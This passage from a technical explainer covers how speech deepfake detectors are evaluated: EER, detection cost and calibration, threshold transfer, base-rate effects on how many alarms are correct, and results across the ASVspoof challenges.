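5. The available pairs are the same before and after, including the pair where the two errors are equal. The EER has not changed.

For example, dividing all the toy scores by 1,000 and adding 0.9 puts them between 0.904 and 0.996. The EER is still 20%, but a user who assumes the scores are probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.5 will now accept every fake.

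The EER and the area under the curve (AUC) depend only on the order of a detector's scores, so neither can show whether the detector is calibrated, meaning whether somebody setting a threshold can take its scores at face value. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) call both measures "calibration-blind" in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*.

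Zhou and Wang (2026) prove the same result in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* and conclude that if a paper reports that an order-preserving correction lowered the EER, either the software has a bug or information about the right answers has leaked into the correction. The proof requires the correction to apply one rule to all recordings. A correction that treats each recording differently can change their order, and so can raise or lower the EER.

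### What happens when a detector keeps its old threshold

Zhou and Wang also measured how much damage a badly placed threshold can do. They used SSL-AASIST, a popular detector that combines a large network trained on unlabelled speech with a smaller one that separates real speech from fake. Its developers had trained it on ASVspoof 2019 and released it, and Zhou and Wang used that version unchanged.

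One detector had an EER of 0.21% on 31,662 test recordings from ASVspoof 2019, at a threshold of 4.97. At the same threshold on the complete In-the-Wild collection, which consists of real and fake recordings of public figures, it rejected 78.7% of the real recordings (about 15,700 of 19,963) and missed 0.3% of the fakes (about 30 or 40 of 11,816). Its EER on that collection was 11.2%, which could make the detector seem worse than before but still usable.

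Zhou and Wang average the two rates and call the result the half total error rate. Here it is 39.5%, while calling every recording fake would give 50%. At the threshold that makes the two rates equal, the average would have been 11.2%, so at least 28 of the 39.5 points come from where the threshold was set and not from how well the detector ranks recordings. Most real recordings in the new collection scored below 4.97, although they still tended to score higher than the fakes.

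The result also shows how rough the conversion to d′ can be. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, error rates of 78.7% and 0.3% would imply an EER of about 16%, rather than the reported 11.2%.

The exact choice of the old threshold made little difference. Thresholds from 4.97 to 5.44 all roughly equalised the errors on ASVspoof 2019, and the upper end would have raised the average error on In-the-Wild to only 40.2%. But a designer who expected unfamiliar recordings might have chosen a much lower threshold, so this detector's false alarm rate need not be 78.7%.

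Zhou and Wang then tried seven automatic corrections that need no labels from the new collection. The most successful one guesses the labels by treating the quarter of recordings with the highest scores as real and the quarter with the lowest as fake. It then shifts and stretches the scores so that a threshold of zero separates the two groups. They also tested this correction on 30,592 recordings from ASVspoof 2021, of which 96% were fake. The table includes another correction, CORAL, which adjusts the detector's measurements of each recording so that their averages and correlations match those of the original data.

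| Collection | Correction | EER | False alarm rate | Missed-fake rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | None | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| In-the-Wild | Guessed labels | 11.2% | 47.3% | 1.5% | 24.4% |
| In-the-Wild | CORAL | 11.1% | 87.2% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | None | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 17.1% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | Guessed labels | 7.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
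| ASVspoof 2021 | CORAL | 7.9% | 30.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% |

Correcting the detector with guessed labels cut the average error on In-the-Wild by more than a third but left the EER unchanged. On ASVspoof 2021, the same correction made the detector accept every recording, giving an average error of 50%. The correction treated a quarter of the recordings as real, but only 1,149 were, so at least 85% of that quarter were fake. It then searched for a boundary between two groups of fakes. When Zhou and Wang ran the fitting procedure for longer, the average error fell to 17.4%, which was still no better than leaving the detector uncorrected.

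The other corrections were no more dependable. Standardising the scores to the same average and spread raised the false alarm rate on In-the-Wild to 89.9%. That method in effect assumes that the two collections have a similar mix of real and fake recordings, but about 90% of the original recordings were fake, compared with 37% of the new ones. Another correction compares each recording's score with those of the 100 recordings most similar to it. This raised the EER to 60%, which is worse than guessing. The reason is probably that the recordings most similar to a fake are often other fakes, so the comparison cancels out the difference the detector had found. None of the three corrections that Zhou and Wang report for both collections reduced the average error on both.

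The audit covers only one detector, and others may lose more or less accuracy when the recordings change. Zhou and Wang recommend that researchers report both error rates, or at least their average, at a threshold carried over from the original data. The two rates are more informative than the average, which again weighs the errors equally.

### Putting a price on each error

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 stopped using the EER as their main measure because users have to set thresholds in advance and the two errors don't matter equally. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a detection cost function (DCF):

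DCF = β × false alarm rate + missed-fake rate

The weight β expresses how much false alarms matter relative to missed fakes:

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fake) × (share of recordings that are real / share that are fake)

The organisers assumed that a missed fake costs ten times as much as a false alarm and that 5% of recordings are fake. This gives β = (1/10) × (95/5) = 1.9. False alarms get the larger weight, although each one costs less, because real recordings are 19 times as common as fakes. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, so a detector with a cost near 1 is hardly worth using.

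In the toy example, the cost at the EER threshold of 50 is 1.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.58. A threshold of 34 raises no false alarms and misses three fakes, for a cost of 0.30. This is the minimum DCF, the lowest cost at any threshold. It corrects the EER's equal weighting of errors, but choosing its threshold still requires knowing which clips are fake. Like the EER, it doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

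The actual DCF is the cost at a threshold that the organisers fixed before anyone saw the results. To use one threshold for all detectors, they had to assume that every score is a log-likelihood ratio, like the score from comparing a statistical model of real speech with one of fake speech.

A score of log 3, or about 1.1, means that the recording is three times as probable if it is real as if it is fake. To keep costs down, a user should accept a recording when rejecting it would cost more on average. By Bayes' rule, that happens when the recording is at least 1/β times as probable under "real" as under "fake", which means when

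score > −log β

With β at 1.9, the threshold is −0.64. The base rate and the costs affect only the threshold, not the score, which reflects the evidence from the recording. Negroni and colleagues note that this suits forensic work, since an expert can report the strength of the evidence and let the court set the threshold.

A detector's score may be called a log-likelihood ratio without being one. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer describe a test. If the detector is well calibrated, a score of log 3 should be three times as common among real recordings as among fakes, and in general a score of log x should be x times as common.

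The log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, measures how far scores fall short of this ideal without picking any single threshold:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e^(−score)) over real recordings + average of log₂(1 + e^(score)) over fakes]

A detector that gives every recording a score of 0 has a Cllr of exactly 1. Confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply: a real recording with a score of +5 adds only 0.01 to the first sum before averaging, but one with a score of −5 adds 7.2. A detector can therefore rank recordings well and still have a Cllr above 1, in which case a user who took its scores at face value would be worse off than one who ignored them. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) presents proper scoring rules, the family of measures that includes Cllr, as a more elegant way to assess calibration than the measure most researchers use.

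### T45 and T27

ASVspoof 5 shows how much these measures can conflict. The table compares three leading entries in the part of the competition that allowed outside training data.

| System | EER | Minimum DCF | Actual DCF | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T36 | 3.41% | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| T27 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |

T45 ranked first because the organisers ranked detectors by minimum DCF. At the preset threshold of −0.64, it was no better than having no detector, because its scores all lay between 0 and 1 and it therefore accepted every fake. T36 had the same problem, although its EER and minimum DCF were almost identical to T27's. T27 would have ranked first by actual DCF.

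T45's developers had no strong reason to avoid this, because the organisers encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but didn't require them, and calibration couldn't improve a team's rank. Fourteen of the 34 entries had an actual DCF of exactly 1. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024), the T45 team's paper, gives the EER of 2.59% and the minimum DCF of 0.075 in its conclusion, but not the actual DCF.

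In a later analysis, Wang and colleagues largely corrected T45's scores with one formula. They treated each score y as the probability that a recording is real and converted it to log(y/(1 − y)). This turns 0.99 into 4.6, 0.5 into 0 and 0.01 into −4.6, so scores for likely fakes fall below the threshold. When they plotted the cost over a wide range of thresholds, the converted scores came close to the best that any order-preserving correction could achieve. The EER and the minimum DCF stayed the same, as expected from the proof.

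T27 did not need this repair because its developers had already calibrated its scores with logistic regression, which learns from labelled recordings how much to shift and scale the scores. Its actual DCF was still 47% above its minimum.

Changes that improve how a detector ranks recordings can also worsen its calibration. In *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mapped the scores of two detectors to the range from 0 to 1 and averaged them. On development data, the combination had a lower EER than the better detector (2.97% against 3.30%) and a lower minimum DCF, but the actual DCF rose from 0.11 to 1.

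### When calibration can wait

Wang and colleagues nevertheless defend measuring discrimination, the ability to separate real from fake, on its own. Better discrimination may require a new design and a lot of computing, while calibration often takes only a simple adjustment of the finished scores. Someone who looked only at the actual DCF would have rejected T45, which separated real from fake better than any other entry. Kinnunen, Lee and Tak also treat calibration as an important but separate problem, though they concede that equal errors won't suit every application.

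This is a good argument for using the EER to compare designs in research. It extends to practical use only if someone has suitable recordings for correcting the scores. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), software for calibrating speaker recognition systems, can fit a correction to one set of scores and apply it either to that same set or to another. Only the second procedure resembles what a bank would have to do.

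Zhang and colleagues tested the second procedure on ASVspoof 5. Their best basic detector had an EER of 8.1% on the evaluation recordings. They had already converted its outputs into log-likelihood ratios much as Wang and colleagues did for T45, while also allowing for the mix of real and fake recordings in the training data. Its Cllr was still 1.28, which shows that the conversion formula isn't always enough. They then fitted a logistic regression to the development recordings, whose fakes came from different attacks. This lowered the Cllr on the evaluation recordings to 0.56 and the actual DCF from 0.417 to 0.224.

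The correction worked well at the competition's preset threshold. Choosing the EER threshold, which requires knowing the answers, would have made both error rates 8.1% and given a DCF of (1.9 + 1) × 0.081, or about 0.23. The correction did slightly better than that, so most of the remaining DCF at the preset threshold probably came from poor discrimination. But judging by its Cllr, the detector may still have been badly calibrated at other thresholds. According to van Leeuwen and Brümmer's formulas, a perfectly calibrated detector with the same EER and bell-shaped scores would have a Cllr of about 0.29.

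Negroni and colleagues found that the choice of calibration recordings matters more than their number. They built five small detectors, each for one kind of flaw in synthetic speech, and added up their calibrated scores. They tried four sets of calibration recordings, and only one brought the Cllr for the combined score below 1. In that set, all five detectors were calibrated on the same pool of fakes from ASVspoof 2019, the collection that also supplied the test recordings. The other three sets used simulated fakes, fakes from ASVspoof 2015, and ASVspoof 2019 fakes divided so that each detector got only the attack that matched its own flaw. With the shared pool, 50 recordings of each type were enough.

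If only the base rate or the costs change, a user with well-calibrated scores just has to move the threshold. But new microphones, kinds of speech or generators can change the scores, and then the old calibration may no longer apply. The scores of the real recordings changed in this way in Zhou and Wang's audit. With labelled recordings from In-the-Wild, they could have found a much better threshold, but the detector's EER would still have been 11.2% instead of 0.21%.

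A bank could set a detector's threshold to control false alarms without using any fakes. If it collected 100 calls from customers whose identity it had confirmed and set the threshold to reject 11 of them, the false alarm rate on similar calls would be 11%, give or take about 6 percentage points. It would not learn the missed-fake rate this way, because that depends on which generators the fraudsters use.

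## Why most alarms are false when fake speech is rare

Someone who receives an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are correct, which is different from both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, a fundamental difficulty is that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. When genuine speech is much more common than fake speech, these false alarms can outnumber the fakes the detector catches.

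The table shows how a detector that misclassifies 3.3% of fakes and 3.3% of real recordings would perform on 100,000 recordings. These error rates are close to the equal error rates of leading entries in ASVspoof 5.

| Fakes among the 100,000 | Fakes flagged | Real recordings flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48,350 | 1,650 | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 967 | 3,267 | 22.8% |
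| 100 | 97 | 3,297 | 2.8% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row. The last row has only 100 fakes, but the detector wrongly flags 3.3% of the 99,900 real recordings, which is almost 3,300 false alarms.

For any mix of recordings,

share of alarms that are right = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all recordings that are fake and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are real and flagged. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the theorem to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. It first illustrates the theorem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about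 a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they commit the base-rate fallacy, which means they ignore how rare the disease is.

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, or about 29 for this detector. For the players in Müller and Choong's game, who caught 71.2% of fakes and wrongly flagged 35.9% of real clips, the factor is about 2. If one recording in a hundred is fake, a player's answer of "fake" raises the odds from 1:99 to about 2:99, so about 2% of such answers would be right.

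Recordings that the detector accepts are almost always real. With one fake in a thousand, it accepts about 3 fakes and 96,603 real recordings, so only about one accepted recording in 29,000 is fake. Much of this accuracy is due to fakes being rare, since someone who accepted every recording without checking would be wrong only once in a thousand times.

### How low the false alarm rate has to be

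Suppose a bank wants at least half of its alarms to be right when one call in a thousand is fake, and wants to catch 95% of the fakes. The correct alarms must then be at least as numerous as the false ones, which gives

false alarm rate ≤ hit rate × base rate / (1 − base rate) = 0.95 × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.00095

The bank can therefore accept a false alarm rate of at most about 0.1%, roughly 1/35 of the 3.3% in the table. For nine in ten alarms to be right, the limit would be about 0.01%.

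When fakes are rare, catching more of them barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. With one fake in a thousand, raising the detector's hit rate from 96.7% to 100% would increase that share from 2.8% to 2.9%, while halving the false alarm rate would increase it to 5.5%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion about intrusion detection. In a hypothetical network with two break-ins among 100,000 events a day, even software that caught both would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct.

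Verifying such a low rate takes many real recordings. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 3,000 independent real recordings. A bank would therefore need to see no false alarms on about 3,000 such recordings before it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set has 138,688 real recordings, but they come from only 737 speakers, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent calls.

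The bank also has to decide what counts as one recording, which Axelsson calls the unit of analysis problem. A detector that scores a five-minute call in four-second pieces makes 75 decisions. If each has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, the detector will flag 7% of real calls at least once. The errors would probably cluster in a few calls with unusual voices or bad lines, which would lower this figure. Even so, a false alarm rate measured on short clips can't be used for whole calls.

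### Test sets with more fake speech than real speech

About 80% of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set is fake. With that mix, 99% of the 3.3% detector's alarms would be right.

This set is fairly typical. In *SoK*, Layton, Tucker and colleagues (2024) examined 23 datasets of fake speech and put the typical share of fakes at 88%. The evaluation set for ASVspoof 2021 was about 97% fake. The network intrusion datasets they used for comparison mostly have the opposite mix.

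Fakes outnumber real recordings in these test sets because one real recording can serve as the source for many fakes. This imbalance doesn't distort the hit rate or the false alarm rate, since each is calculated from only one kind of recording. But accuracy and the share of alarms that are correct both depend on the mix of real and fake recordings, so it is misleading to report them as if they applied where the mix is different.

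A mostly fake training set can also build the wrong base rate into a detector. If a network is trained on nine fakes for every real recording, its output may be a probability that is correct only for that mix. An output of 50% would then mean that such a recording is nine times as common among real recordings as among fakes, and a user who set the threshold there would reject a lot of real speech.

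Layton and colleagues tested this by retraining a detector called RawNet2 with different mixes of real and fake speech and running it on almost 150,000 recordings, all of them real. The detector flagged 54.4% of these recordings as fake when 90% of its training data was fake, and 0.09% when 25% was. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers changed the mix by adding real speech from LibriSpeech, and the test also included other LibriSpeech recordings, so the detector may have learned to recognise audiobooks. A test without fakes also can't show how many fakes the retrained detector would miss.

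The same paper works through the example of a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, about four of them fake. The detector with the best published equal error rate on ASVspoof 2021 catches all four but also flags 1,182 real calls, so about one alarm in 297 is correct. The paper gives one in 333, apparently because of rounding. The paper's assumed base rate of 1 in 1,074 comes from a general benchmark for call-centre fraud, not a count of fake voices.

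Most of those false alarms come from the choice of threshold. Layton and colleagues used the default, at which the detector wrongly flags 26.9% of real recordings, although its equal error rate in their tests was 4.1%. At the equal-error threshold, it would wrongly flag about 182 real calls, and about one alarm in 47 would be correct. This also weakens their finding that a much simpler detector, with an equal error rate of 25.5%, gives more trustworthy alarms. The finding holds at the default thresholds, but changing one of them reverses it.

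### What is known about real base rates

Some of the most detailed public figures for call centres come from Pindrop, a company that sells detectors to them. Its *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) covers more than 130 million calls from 2024. The last row of the table is calculated from two of the report's figures.

| Type of call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Flagged as synthetic or as a replayed recording | 0.94% (1 in 106) |
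| Flagged as synthetic | 0.33% (about 1 in 300) |
| Fraudulent, with any kind of voice | 0.17% (1 in 599) |
| Confirmed fraud with a synthetic or replayed voice | 0.0015% (about 1 in 67,000) |

The base rate therefore depends heavily on what the bank counts as a fake. Some synthetic voices belong to virtual assistants or to people with disabilities, and Pindrop notes that a television in the background can look like a replay. If every synthetic voice counts as a fake, about 9% of the 3.3% detector's alarms would be correct. If only confirmed fraud counts, about one in 2,300 would be. The true rate of malicious fakes is probably between the rates of confirmed fraud and of all synthetic voices, because a fake that fools everyone is never confirmed as fraud.

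The first two rows also have the problem that this section is about, since Pindrop counted synthetic calls with its own detector. The share of calls that a detector flags includes its false alarms, and removing them gives

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector catches 95% of synthetic calls, has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and flags 0.33% of all calls, then 0.24% of calls are synthetic. If the false alarm rate is 0.3%, only 0.03% of calls are synthetic, and if it is 0.33%, there may be no synthetic calls.

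The trend is somewhat reassuring. The share of calls flagged as synthetic or replayed rose from 0.12% in the first quarter to 2.11% in the last. If the detector and the real calls had stayed the same, the false alarm rate could not have exceeded 0.12%, and nearly all the last quarter's alarms would have been right. But Pindrop expanded its training data from 120 speech generators to 500 in a year, so the detector may have been rather different by the end of 2024. The report also gives the 0.33% as the full-year figure in one place and as the fourth-quarter figure in another.

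Such figures tend to be repeated without their qualifications. In a 2025 announcement with the telecoms company BT, a Pindrop executive described the 1 in 106 calls as "showing signs of deepfake activity", although about two-thirds of them were suspected replays. Pindrop has since reported that "AI fraud" rose by 1,210% in 2025. According to CIO Dive, this is based on internal data from more than 50 large American customers. The increase doesn't give a base rate, because it is reported without a starting level or a total number of calls.

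For social media, Pindrop reports that 40% of the files it analysed in late 2024 were deepfakes. Users had uploaded these files to its detection service, and people have more reason to check a recording they already distrust. The 40% may be a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next upload to that service is fake, but it is weak evidence of how often people come across deepfakes online. Layton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no study gave a base rate for deepfakes on the internet, and there still seems to be no good figure.

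There doesn't seem to be a figure for how common fake speech is in forensic casework either. A single figure might not be much use anyway, because recordings usually reach a laboratory after someone has disputed them, and the grounds for dispute vary from case to case.

### How costs move the threshold

A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, since missing a fake may do far more harm than checking a real call. The detection cost function in ASVspoof 5 combines the severity of each error with the base rate in its weight β. Wang and colleagues assumed that a missed fake is ten times as bad as a false alarm and that 5% of recordings are fake, which makes β about 1.9. They chose both figures for a hypothetical application rather than measuring them. The 5% doesn't depend on the evaluation set, where 80% of recordings are fake, because the organisers measured the two error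 rates separately and weighted them afterwards.

The same β can describe very different situations. A bank where one call in a thousand is fake would have a β of 1.9 only if a missed fake cost about 526 times as much as a false alarm. If a missed fake cost only ten times as much as a false alarm, β would be 99.9, and the bank should use a different threshold.

The table keeps the costs at 10 to 1 and varies the prior. It assumes a perfectly calibrated detector with an equal error rate of 3.3%, whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width. As in ASVspoof 5, higher scores mean a recording is more likely to be real, and the best threshold is −log β.

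| Prior probability of a fake | β | Call "fake" below a score of | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 2.30 | 99.3% | 11.3% | 90% |
| 5% | 1.9 | −0.64 | 95.2% | 2.2% | 69% |
| 1% | 9.9 | −2.29 | 88.8% | 0.7% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | −4.60 | 72.1% | 0.1% | 42% |

As fakes become rarer, the detector needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. If one recording in a thousand is fake, it should raise an alarm only when the recording is at least about 100 times as probable if fake as if real. Moving the threshold to this level raises the share of alarms that are correct from 2.8% to 42%, but it also raises the share of fakes missed from 3.3% to 28%.

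All four thresholds follow from one rule, which is to flag a recording when flagging it is expected to do less harm than letting it through. If a missed fake is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the rule flags any recording with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being fake. Even a perfectly set threshold can therefore produce more false alarms than correct ones.

Real detectors may do worse than the last row suggests, because that row assumes scores follow bell curves even at the extremes, where real scores often don't. But raising the threshold for calling a recording fake reliably lowers both the false alarm rate and the hit rate. When Layton and colleagues raised it from 50% to 99% in the original RawNet2, the false alarm rate fell from 36.2% to 1% and the hit rate from 95.9% to 53%. If one recording in a thousand were fake, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 0.3% to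 about 5%.

### Leaving the prior to the court

A forensic expert usually can't choose the prior probability that a recording is fake. It depends on who had a motive to forge the recording, where it came from and whether the speaker was somewhere else at the time, which are matters for the court. The expert can instead report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the acoustic evidence is if the recording is fake than if it is real.

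Anyone can then combine the ratio with their own prior:

odds of a fake after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 30. A judge who initially thought the recording was as likely to be fake as real should now think it is 97% likely to be fake. A judge who initially thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fake should now put it at 3%. Their conclusions differ only because they viewed the rest of the case differently, not because they disagree about the audio. Reading a ratio of 30 as "30 to 1 that the recording is fake" is therefore correct for the first judge but wrong for the second.

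In the full report on ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for encouraging teams to submit log-likelihood ratios, which are already well established in forensic voice comparison. A ratio for each recording is also more informative than an alarm. An alarm from the 3.3% detector multiplies the odds that the speech is fake by 29 on average, but a recording that only just crosses the detector's equal-error threshold may be about as probable if the speech is real as if it is fake.

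However, the ratio depends on which collection of real speech and which collection of fakes the expert compares the recording with, and the expert has to justify both choices.

### People who rarely hear a fake

The calculations so far assume that the hit rate and the false alarm rate stay the same when fakes become rare. That is reasonable for a program with a fixed threshold and similar recordings, but less so for people, who adjust how they judge recordings when fakes are rare.

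In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work attributed much of this "prevalence effect" to a shift in response bias rather than to poorer sensitivity. People who rarely find anything become more inclined to answer "nothing there".

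There seems to be no comparable experiment on fake speech, but we can roughly estimate the effect using signal detection theory. The 2026 players had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.92. If their hit rate fell to 40% with the same sensitivity, their false alarm rate would fall to about 12%. With one fake in a hundred, about 3% of their alarms would be right instead of 2%, and they would miss 60% of the fakes instead of 29%.

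Tests in which half or more of the clips are fake may therefore overstate both how many fakes people catch in everyday life and how often they doubt real speech. Müller and Choong's false alarm rate could be particularly unrepresentative because their game had a high share of fakes and gave feedback. Erscoi and Kinnunen argue more broadly that existing benchmarks don't reflect how people encounter synthetic speech.

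False alarms also change how people respond to a detector. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson cites old security advice that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during working hours, when the staff are used to it going off by mistake.

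### When an alarm only leads to another check

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if a bank treats each alarm only as a reason to look more closely. In the example with 100 fakes among 100,000 calls, the 3.3% detector reduces the number of calls to review from 100,000 to 3,393. At three minutes each, the reviews take about 170 hours, or less than two hours for each fake caught. That could easily be worthwhile if a successful fraud costs thousands of dollars and a review only delays the customer briefly. It would not be worthwhile if each alarm froze an account.

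The result depends on what the review consists of. Suppose the bank runs another detector with the same error rates on the flagged calls, and acts only if both flag a call. Suppose also that their errors are independent. This means that the extra detector is no more likely to flag a real call because the original one did, and no more likely to miss a fake because the original one found it hard. Then

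fakes flagged by both = 100 × 0.967 × 0.967 ≈ 94

real calls flagged by both = 99,900 × 0.033 × 0.033 ≈ 109

The share of correct alarms rises from 2.8% to 46%, but about three more fakes go undetected. If the reviewer is instead an employee who can tell fake speech from real as well as the players in the game could, about 69 fakes and 1,184 real calls remain flagged, and only 5.5% of the alarms are correct.

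The benefit of an extra detector depends on its errors being independent of the original's, but a bad line or an unusual voice may mislead both. If the extra detector also flags half of the real calls that the original flagged, 1,648 false alarms remain and about 5% of alarms are correct, even though each detector still has an overall false alarm rate of 3.3%. People and detectors also share some errors, as they did in the comparison by Warren and colleagues.

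*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" for network security, an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. A bank could similarly wait for several alarms about one caller, but clips of one voice aren't independent, which would weaken the policy.

A check that doesn't use the audio is more likely to be independent. The bank could hang up and call the customer's registered number, which works equally well however good the clone is, unless the fraudster has also taken over the number. Security questions are less dependable. Pindrop analysed 2,490 fraudulent calls to ten financial institutions and found that the callers answered such questions correctly 53% of the time on average. If the bank cleared every flagged caller who passed, it would let through about half of the fakes the detector had caught.

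## Detector results across the five ASVspoof challenges

Many published error rates for detectors come from the ASVspoof competitions, named after automatic speaker verification (ASV), the voice recognition that the organisers originally wanted to protect. The five rounds were held in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024. The first four are out of date because their fakes predate today's voice cloning. The full report on the 2024 round, called ASVspoof 5, came out in 2026, but the detectors it covers are already two years old.

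### How a round works

The organisers first release labelled recordings for training and a development set for comparing versions of a detector. They then release evaluation recordings without revealing which are fake. Each team returns a score for every recording, and the organisers calculate the error rates and rank the teams.

Some or all of the fakes in the evaluation set come from systems absent from the training data. The 2015 round showed that detectors can do well on familiar attacks and much worse on new ones. According to Sahidullah and colleagues, five of its ten attacks were in the training data and five were new. The fourth-placed team had an average equal error rate (EER) of 0.003% on the familiar attacks and 5.23% on the new ones. The winners had the highest EER of the top five teams on the familiar attacks, at 0.41%, but the lowest on the new ones, at 2.01%.

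The real speech used for training and evaluation in a round has usually come from the same collection. A typical round therefore tests detectors on new attacks but a familiar kind of recording, which is easier than the task a bank or newsroom needs a detector to do.

The table's 2015 and 2017 results come from Sahidullah and colleagues, the 2021 results from *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), and the ASVspoof 5 results from Wang and colleagues. Baselines are detectors the organisers supply for comparison.

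| Round and task | Real speech | Fakes in the evaluation set | New since training | Ranked by | Best EER | Best baseline EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 106 speakers, high-quality microphone | 10 TTS and VC systems | 5 systems | Average EER | 1.21% | – |
| 2017 | 42 speakers, phones and tablets | Replayed recordings | Most rooms and devices | EER | 6.73% | – |
| 2019 | About 100 speakers, studio | 13 TTS and VC systems; simulated replays | Most systems | Tandem cost | – | – |
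| 2021, logical access | 48 speakers, studio | The 13 systems from 2019, over phone systems | Most systems, phone systems | Tandem cost | 1.32% | 9.26% |
| 2021, deepfake | Studio and other collections | More than 100 systems | Most systems, compression | EER | 15.64% | 22.38% |
| 2021, physical access | Studio speech played in nine rooms | Replayed recordings | Rooms and devices | Tandem cost | 24.25% | 38.07% |
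| ASVspoof 5, closed | Audiobooks, almost 2,000 speakers | 16 attacks | All attacks, compression | Minimum DCF | 8.61% | 29.12% |
| ASVspoof 5, open | Same | Same | Same | Minimum DCF | 2.59% | – |

"Logical access" means the attacker feeds fake speech straight into a phone line or computer. "Physical access" means the attacker plays a recording to a microphone. The tandem cost combines the errors of a detector with those of the speaker recognition system it protects.

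Sixty-three teams took part in the 2019 challenge, and more than half of them did better than two baseline detectors, according to the organisers' report, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019). That round was the first to include fake speech made with deep neural networks.

### Why the results form no trend

The lowest equal error rate was 1.21% in 2015, 6.73% in 2017, and from 1.32% to 24.25% in 2021. These figures don't show whether detectors got better or worse, because the organisers changed the task, the recordings and the scoring between challenges.

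The 2017 round had no synthetic speech. Its attacks were recordings of real people played through loudspeakers, so a detector had to pick up traces of the playback. In the 2021 physical access task, a loudspeaker also stood in for the live person in the "real" speech, so the detector had to tell speech that had been through one loudspeaker from speech that had been through two.

The replays in 2019 were computer simulations without background noise. In a later analysis, *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), the organisers reported substantial gaps between results on these simulations and on real replays with noise. They warned that detectors of synthetic speech would probably also do worse in real conditions.

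The organisers also changed how they calculated the EER. In 2015, they calculated a separate EER for each attack and averaged the ten results, so each attack had its own threshold. In 2017, they pooled the scores for all attacks and used one threshold. Pooling would usually give a higher EER for the same scores.

The results of RawNet2, a detector the organisers used as a baseline in both 2021 and ASVspoof 5, give a rough idea of how much the difficulty varied. The organisers trained it on each round's data. Its EER in 2021 was 9.5% for logical access, 22.4% for deepfakes and 48.6% for physical access, and its EER in ASVspoof 5 was 36.0%. An EER of 9% was good enough for second place in the closed condition of ASVspoof 5 but would have been ordinary in the 2021 logical access task.

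### The 2021 deepfake task

The 2021 round had no new training data, so teams had to train on the 2019 recordings, which included only 20 speakers. For six weeks, they could submit up to three sets of scores a day and see their results on part of the test data. They then had four days to submit one final set of scores for the rest.

During the six weeks, the best EER on the deepfake task fell from 11.6% to 0.10%, but in the final evaluation it was 15.64%. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed this gap to overfitting: teams had tuned their detectors to the recordings they got feedback on. With up to 126 attempts, a team could keep whichever changes happened to work on those recordings.

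The final evaluation also included attacks, recording conditions and compression methods that were absent from the earlier recordings. This difference, which Yamagishi and colleagues also mention, probably explains much of the gap. In the logical access task, teams had just as many attempts, but the best tandem cost rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. Repeated feedback seems to have worsened final results most where the final recordings were of a different kind. The organisers could have separated the two effects by holding back some recordings of the same kind as those in the feedback phase.

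The best EER for logical access, 1.32%, is much lower partly because the task was closer to the previous round. Its fakes came from the same 13 systems as in 2019 and imitated the same 48 speakers, so researchers had had two years to find designs that worked on them. The main change was that the organisers sent the recordings through internet calls and a public telephone network. The result shows that the best detector could cope with phone lines, but it is weak evidence of how well detectors handle new kinds of fake speech. Quoting it as the state of the art in 2021 would leave out a result twelve times as high from the same competition.

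### ASVspoof 5

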